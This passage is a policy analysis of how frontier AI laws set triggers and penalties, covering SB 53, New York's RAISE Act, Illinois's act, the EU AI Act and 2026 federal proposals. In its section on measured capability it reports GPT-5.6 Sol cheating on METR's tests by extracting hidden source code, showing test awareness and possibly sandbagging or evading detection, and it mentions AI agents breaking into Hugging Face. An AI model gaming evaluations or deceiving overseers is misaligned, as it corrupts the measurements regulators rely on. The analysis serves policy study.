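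Falling compute prices affect thresholds set in dollars differently from those set in operations. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. After that time, a developer can use twice as much compute without crossing a fixed dollar threshold. Reaching a fixed operations threshold costs half as much, so the rule starts to cover smaller companies.

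### Measured capability

Capability is closer to what worries legislators, but companies have mostly defined it in words. Among the policies METR compares, Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them. OpenAI's is whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021. Both are standards, because a court would have to decide how much help is significant or meaningful, whereas a bright-line rule would need a test score.

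A developer or outside tester can score a model only once it exists, and the score may not reveal all its capabilities. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, people may understand a model's full capabilities better after it is on the market. Anything they learn then comes too late to trigger a rule about release.

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a score can be. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.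 The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

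METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. OpenAI would cite the estimate of 11.3 hours, and the regulator would cite the estimate of 270. If the court discarded the cheating attempts, the interval would run from well below the limit to far above it, and whichever side had to prove its case would probably lose.

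The legislature could specify in advance that cheating counts as failure. The court would then have one number, but a model could stay under the limit by cheating more. METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the law would have to fix the wording too. Drink-driving laws deal with imperfect instruments similarly, by specifying an approved device and a limit for its reading, but no one would rely on a breathalyser whose reading could rise more than twentyfold depending on how the police scored it. If the law also fixed the tasks, developers could train their models on them.

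A court could make better use of such a number as evidence under a general duty of care, where it could hear why the estimates differ. METR took a similar approach when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

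Models may also recognise when they are being tested. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. It did not report that the model deliberately underperformed, but a model that can recognise a test could in principle do so. METR was reassured that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough to catch, and said it might worry more if a later model seemed to behave better, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A low score would be hard for a court to interpret, because the model could be either weak or deliberately underperforming.

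Painter had already described a more basic problem in 2025. A tester can show that a model has an ability just by seeing it succeed, but to show that it lacks one, the tester must keep making the tasks harder until the model fails, and must have good reason to think that those tasks represent the real danger. He warned that such tasks were getting harder to create. METR had spent months designing research tasks that took experts eight hours, and models were already doing about as well as the experts did in their first two hours.

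### The incentive not to find a danger

A company that judges its own model also has a reason to prefer a lower estimate of the danger, because crossing a threshold can lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for the February 2026 rewrite, since it could make estimates of the danger misleading.

A developer can skew its test results without lying. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that each reasonable way of running the test has an even chance of putting it below. A developer that runs the test once will get a result below the threshold half the time. If it runs three independent versions and relies on the lowest result, it will get one below the threshold seven times in eight. It could also stop looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities once it has a convenient result, and each of these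 decisions might be easy to defend.

The consequences of crossing a threshold tempt developers to hide that they have crossed it, but they also make thresholds useful by giving developers more reason to prepare. Painter says that companies which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards hire more safety and security staff, because managers realise that unfinished safety work could one day delay a model.

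Anthropic's rewrite made crossing a threshold less burdensome, which reduced the temptation to deny that one had been crossed. A legislature could instead keep the burden but have outsiders run the tests, so that the developer no longer decides whether a threshold has been crossed. The outsiders would need enough access to test properly and enough independence to report an unwelcome result. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

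Outside testers can have a milder version of the developer's incentive if the developer chooses them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports this and adds that the governor's expert panel recommended that California consider assigning the auditors itself. Companies would then no longer choose their auditors, but the auditors would still face the uncertainty that METR did.

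A legislature can also require an outside test of every new frontier model before release, regardless of its capabilities. A company then cannot escape the test by declaring its model harmless.

### Conduct

A conduct trigger is something the company does, such as starting to train a model, letting its staff use it or releasing it. To enforce a rule against release without an outside test, a court needs to know when the company released the model and whether an independent tester had finished testing it by then. Anyone can see a public release, and the tester can supply a dated report. The regulator could also prevent a breach by asking to see the report before the release.

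Companies might try to avoid the rule by describing a release as a trial for a few partners, or a new model as an update. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, California's law requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, available to a third party. That covers a trial with partners, but somebody still has to decide which modifications are substantial.

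A release trigger also misses models that a company keeps for itself, which may matter most if AI is helping to build its successors. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei would therefore require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, Mynavi News reports.

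The start of internal use is harder to define than a sale, because engineers try out unfinished versions during training and other staff may get access gradually. A law could set the starting point at the first task that anyone outside the training team gives the model. But people outside the company would not see that happen, so enforcement would depend on the company's logs, embedded evaluators or employees willing to report a breach.

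An incident can also trigger a rule, and Painter suggested incident reports as one alternative to capability tests. The legislature then has to decide how serious an incident must be. Campaigners want California to lower its threshold to cover events like the AI hackings of 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Even with a lower threshold, the rule would take effect only after something had gone wrong.

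The biggest gap in a simple testing rule is that it sets no consequence for a bad result. A company could commission the test, learn that its model would help a novice make a weapon, and release the model anyway. The rule would still do some good, because people outside the company would know about the danger, but blocking the release would require another rule or an official with the power to decide.

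### Three invented models

A legislature might consider four triggers for a rule: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, a dangerous score on a biology test, and release without an outside test.

Model A is large but weak. A company with $2 billion in revenue trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has released it. Model B is small but strong. A start-up with $50 million in revenue adapted it from another company's model, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations in total, and has released it. Model C is strong. A company with $20 billion in revenue trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and only the company's own staff use it. No outsider has tested any of the three models.

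| | Compute | Revenue | Capability | Release without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: large, weak | Triggered | Triggered | Not triggered | Triggered |
| Model B: small, strong | Not triggered | Not triggered | Triggered, if someone tests it well | Triggered |
| Model C: strong, internal | Triggered | Triggered | Triggered, if testers get access | Not triggered |

Only the capability trigger separates the dangerous models from the harmless one, and it works only if someone runs a good test. The release trigger could require such a test for Model B, but a legislature would have to limit it to certain models. Otherwise, every student who put a small model online would need an outside tester. If the legislature limited the rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would again not cover Model B.

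A better combination would require an outside test before release or internal use of any model above 10²⁵ operations. It would cover all three models, though Model A would be tested needlessly. As computing became cheaper, it would also cover a growing number of harmless models, so the required test would need to be fairly cheap, at least at first. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice to attach lighter duties to cruder measures. A developer that reached Model B's abilities with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would still escape the requirement.

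Some of these lines would be bright in practice. Courts can easily establish a company's revenue, the date it first sold a new model and whether it had a tester's report by then. Compute is nearly as clear if a developer trains one model from scratch and goes well over the limit, but much less clear if it builds on older models or on data those models generated. The start of internal use can be a bright line only if inspectors can see the company's records. A limit on a capability score would be harder to apply, however precise it looked in a statute, because with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol the court would first have to decide which of METR's three estimates to accept.

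## What the laws in force require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows covered developers to weaken their safety frameworks without anyone's permission, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have copied this arrangement. The EU's AI Act leaves developers less freedom because the duty to reduce risk is in the Act itself, which they cannot amend.

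Only SB 53 and the AI Act were in force at the end of November 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's main duties begin a year later.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, puts most duties on "large" frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses internally.

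The legislature did not set any of the thresholds or choose any of the safeguards. Even a company with lax thresholds complies if it describes them and does what it has described.

Under SB 53, if a company's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before every release and the company releases a model after two, California's attorney general can sue. The framework and the dates of testing and release would be enough to prove the breach. The same release is lawful if the company first changes "four weeks" to "two weeks" in its framework. SB 53 lets companies write their own bright-line rules and makes those rules enforceable until the companies change them. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" gives the attorney general much less to enforce.

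The 30-day period also starts after the change, so a company need not warn the public beforehand. On a literal reading, it could amend its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the amendment four weeks later. That would be risky, because a large developer must publish a report with each new model summarising what it did under its framework, and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance. But even if a company publishes the change immediately, it has made the decision before outsiders can object.

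SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, which is all that SB 53 would have required. SB 53 probably did not apply to that promise, since Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law and still described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the law makes enforceable. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers both documents, because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

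The clearest rules in SB 53 are its deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not be easy to decide whether an incident qualifies. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

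The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may not have counted as a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Lawyers could then have argued about whether a test of hacking ability was also a test designed to provoke deception.

Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but the civil penalties in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) apply only to large frontier developers.

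### New York and Illinois

New York's amended law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, is largely a copy of SB 53 with shorter deadlines. Illinois's law is similar but also requires an annual audit. For Illinois, the table uses the General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it, and the starting dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

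| Duty of a large developer | California | New York | Illinois | What determines a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with its own framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | The company's own wording |
| Publish a material change and the reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | A date, once a change counts as material |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | A date, once an incident qualifies |
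| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | A date, once the danger is known |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Whether an audit took place |
| File ownership and contact details | No | Every two years | Every year | Whether the filing is current |
| Maximum penalty for most breaches | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | |

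New York and Illinois forbid a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model only if it has failed to file a disclosure statement or pay its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and does not cover the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

New York's law leaves more room for new requirements than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to require notice before a company changes its framework. A rule that let the office reject the change would be much harder to justify under a power over reporting and publication.

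The Illinois audit is the most important addition, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must see unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents and report any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

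Like the White House accord, the audit would make it harder for a developer to break its framework secretly, but no harder to change it openly. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the soft pressure that Saurous described to the California Senate would remain. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously.

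### The limits that California and New York dropped

Legislators in both states first passed bills that would have restricted the release of dangerous models. California's was SB 1047. The Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have required safety tests before release and barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Before training a model, a developer would also have needed the ability to shut it down fully, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.

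Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. In the veto message, quoted by The Hill, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, whose duties depend on training compute and company size, so it can miss a small but dangerous model. Missing such a model matters less under SB 53 because the duties are lighter, but the law also gives less protection against the models it does cover.

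New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered cheaper models trained on the output of such a model, if that training cost the developer more than $5 million. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes the act as barring developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

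Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed the limit on release.

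Hochul's complaint about specificity was partly justified, because "unreasonable risk" is a broad standard rather than a precise rule. The legislature could have made the limit more precise, for example by requiring a named outside test and stating what result would block a release. That would have meant choosing a pass mark, which is hard with the tests available. Removing the limit avoided the vagueness but left each company to decide how much risk was acceptable.

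### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply. Under Article 55, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk must test the model, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are standards, but they do not depend on the company's own framework. A developer that stopped adequately protecting its model weights could break the Act even if it had first rewritten its framework to allow this. It could lawfully drop a safeguard only if the remaining ones were still adequate. The European Commission would judge that first, and the EU's Court of Justice could review its decision.

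The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. It also promises to record the reasons for any change to the framework and to send the new version within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

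Much of the code therefore resembles SB 53, in that companies set the level of risk at which they must stop. The main difference is that if the Commission disagrees with a company, it can demand documents, test the model itself, and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. None of the three state laws gives an official those powers. A capable and independent regulator with the Commission's powers would be close to the impartial judge in the earlier invented example.

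The Act also sets some fixed rules, including the two-week deadline for reporting that a model will cross the compute threshold. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of social scoring, but these bans have little to do with whether a developer may release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

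The EU AI Act mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because it regulates what companies put on the EU market. California's SB 53 does require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If AI systems start building their successors inside a laboratory, Californian officials may hear about the danger before European officials do, but will have fewer powers to act on it.

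### Whether the fines would deter anyone

As in the two-company game, a fine deters a company only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. The three state laws cap fines at fixed sums. The AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table shows how long three companies would take to earn enough revenue to cover these fines. The first has just enough revenue to count as a large developer, and the second is invented. The third is Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, which reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024.

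| Annual revenue | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | Fine of 3 per cent of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days | 11 days |
| $20 billion | 26 minutes | 79 minutes | 11 days |
| $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | 90 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 11 days |

Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue has promised a month of outside testing, but could earn an extra $200 million by skipping it and beating a rival to market. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the expected penalty would exceed the gain if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were above one in three.

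The state fines apply to each violation, and a court might find several violations in one release. But if the company paid $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, it would take 68 violations for the total to pass $200 million. The original RAISE Act had maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The larger is still only about 13 hours of this company's revenue.

A company caught breaking the law may lose customers and employees as well as being fined, and investors may sue if it misled them. For a company with a reputation for safety, a court ruling that it broke its own promises could easily cost more than $1 million. The published report of the Illinois audit will probably deter companies more than the fine that might follow.

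Detection also depends on employees. SB 53 protects those who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and lets them sue an employer that retaliates. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois's act has similar protections, while New York's amended act has none.

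Larger fines would make a company less likely to break its framework, but they would also give it more reason to weaken the framework first. Under all three state laws, a company can easily publish a weaker version without penalty, however large the fines for breaking the old one. A company that feared a fine of several billion dollars would probably promise less or use vaguer terms. Legislators can avoid this by setting a minimum that companies cannot amend, as the EU has tried to do with a general duty, or by making it harder to change a framework.

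### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by the end of November 2026, so no company could have broken them. By then, California had been able to seek penalties for eleven months, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August.

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had complied with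 the law.

If the attorney general took such a case to court, the judge would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. A company that writes its own rules can leave them unclear, by accident or on purpose, and then argue for the reading that suits it. The ambiguity would have been easier to remove if a regulator had reviewed the framework before it took effect.

The public will also learn little about the incidents that companies report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, but the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

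*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment and released in November, examines how California should implement SB 53. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for legislators to know which rules will work. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose and disclose their safety practices, and the state checks what they say. The report says California still has work to do, including strengthening the organisations that evaluate models, making sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, deciding how detailed safety frameworks should be, and preparing for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable successors without human involvement. It also says SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject.

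SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports but gives it no express power to inspect a developer or test a model. The state therefore depends heavily on the attorney general, whistleblowers and outside researchers to find out whether the reports are true.

The authors know the law well, and several have since taken jobs related to it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit from a law that lets them choose their own safeguards, though this doesn't make the authors' argument for flexibility wrong.

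From 2027, SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are good tests of a bright-line trigger, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

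### The attempt to override state law

President Trump has tried since December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI on their own. An executive order he signed that month told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override, or pre-empt, one, the administration generally needs Congress to act or a court to rule that the state law conflicts with existing federal law.

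On 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Its proposal would stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that this is an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws, such as fraud laws, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

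If Congress adopted those proposals without adding any federal safety duties, the main provisions of all three state laws would probably no longer apply, leaving only the voluntary White House accord. A company that broke its published framework would then face no penalty under any American AI safety law, although it could still face other claims if it misled investors or customers.

The administration has a reasonable argument for a single national law, because if states adopt conflicting definitions and deadlines, companies will spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on testing. So far, though, the three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard. Few developers would want to withhold a model from California, New York and Illinois, so most have good reason to follow the strictest deadline everywhere.

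Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan federal bills that would require audits or tests before release, but none had become law by late November. California and New York can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

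## Proposals to test models and block their release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Until then, Anthropic had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei had considered the dangers too poorly understood for stricter rules in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 he thought they were clear enough, largely because Anthropic's Mythos model had shown what frontier AI could do to computer security.

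Five proposals for a federal law resemble this one to varying degrees. In the fullest version, the law defines which developers and models it covers. Outsiders test a covered model and report what they find to the government, the public or both. An official or a judge then decides whether the danger justifies action. The developer can appeal, and if it loses, it must add safeguards, restrict access to the model or withdraw it.

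Most of the AI proposals would let a developer release its model unless the government found a reason to stop it, so a model with unclear test results could usually be released. Aircraft makers face a stricter process. They must show the FAA that a new design meets the agency's safety standards before an airline can carry passengers in it, and unclear evidence is not enough.

### The proposals of June 2026

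Amodei's essay came with a legislative plan, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations if its annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending threshold would include a rich start-up with no revenue, which California's SB 53 misses. Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review.

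Anthropic left open how to block a model, but suggested that a government agency might act on any of four violations: the developer had not published a required report or evaluation, the evaluator was biased or unqualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

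A court could usually establish the first violation by checking whether the documents existed, so this part comes close to a bright-line rule. If a company skipped its outside evaluation to beat a rival to market, the agency could act without proving that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days earlier. It gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

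In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. That would be harder in a race. If several companies finished models in the same month, CAISI would be busiest just when each company was most eager to release, and it would miss more of its deadlines. Khan also notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", though several of its proposed duties depend on the term. She suggests that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

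Even so, under OpenAI's plan, someone outside the company would usually examine a model before its release. A company that ignored a bad report would have to do so publicly, and might lose customers as a result.

In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its provisions on frontier AI cover CAISI, transparency, independent audits and assessments, and whistleblower protections. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that dealt only with frontier AI and would expressly allow the government to stop a model.

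### The FRONTIER Act

That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them would have to report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model. The other duties depend on size, measured over the previous three years:

| | Revenue | AI spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
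| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an annual audit |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously |

A developer would count as large only if it met both thresholds, so a start-up with no revenue would be exempt from these duties however much it spent. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

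Like SB 53, the bill would let a developer change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. But the framework would still have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. A very large developer's verifier would judge whether its safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed its own rules. If such a developer dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, the verifier would have to decide whether the remaining safeguards were adequate.

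The verifier would apply a loose standard, because the bill accepts any safeguards that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. It would pass even if a further safeguard costing $10 million would halve the risk. The developer also knows more than the verifier about the benefits and has an incentive to exaggerate them.

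The verifier would report to the developer and the government at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the fixes were adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, which would give it some reason to be strict. But the developer would choose the verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct.

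If the verifier found inadequate safeguards and an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

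The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its development or its use inside the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

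Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, but breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. In an earlier example, a company could gain $200 million by skipping a month of testing. At $1 million a day, it would owe $30 million for the month and still gain $170 million. If it defied an emergency order for 30 days, it could owe $300 million.

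### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Business Today described in *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department. To suspend the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could stop a model on its own.

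| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for coverage | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus high revenue or spending | The "most capable" models, with no figure given | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | No figure made public |
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator | CAISI, before release | The developer, then a licensed verifier if it is very large | The developer, then a registered evaluator |
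| Who decides | An agency, perhaps through a court | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| What the government must show to block a model | One of four violations | It cannot block a model | An imminent catastrophic risk | A near-term risk of harm above a fixed size, from a listed cause |
| Does release wait for approval? | No | No, but it waits for CAISI's evaluation or deadline | No | No |
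| Penalty | Rises with revenue and repeated violations | Not specified | $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an order | No figure made public |
| Effect on state law | Overrides it only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state frontier safety laws | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incidents | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incidents |

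Under the bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable, near-term danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control.

The proposal's two numbers, its 72-hour deadline and its choice of court are fixed, so they leave little room for argument. But fixed numbers produce odd results near the threshold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* notes that a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would escape federal action.

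Despite its numbers, the test is mostly a standard rather than a bright-line rule, because the numbers refer to harm that has not happened and that a court cannot measure. Someone has to estimate how bad the harm would be, then judge whether it is foreseeable and near enough. The draft, as reported, also fixes the size of the harm but not its probability. A model with a 90 per cent chance of causing $900 million in damage has an expected cost of $810 million and falls outside the test. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion has an expected cost of only $2 million, yet it could fall inside if a judge treated so small a chance as a foreseeable risk.

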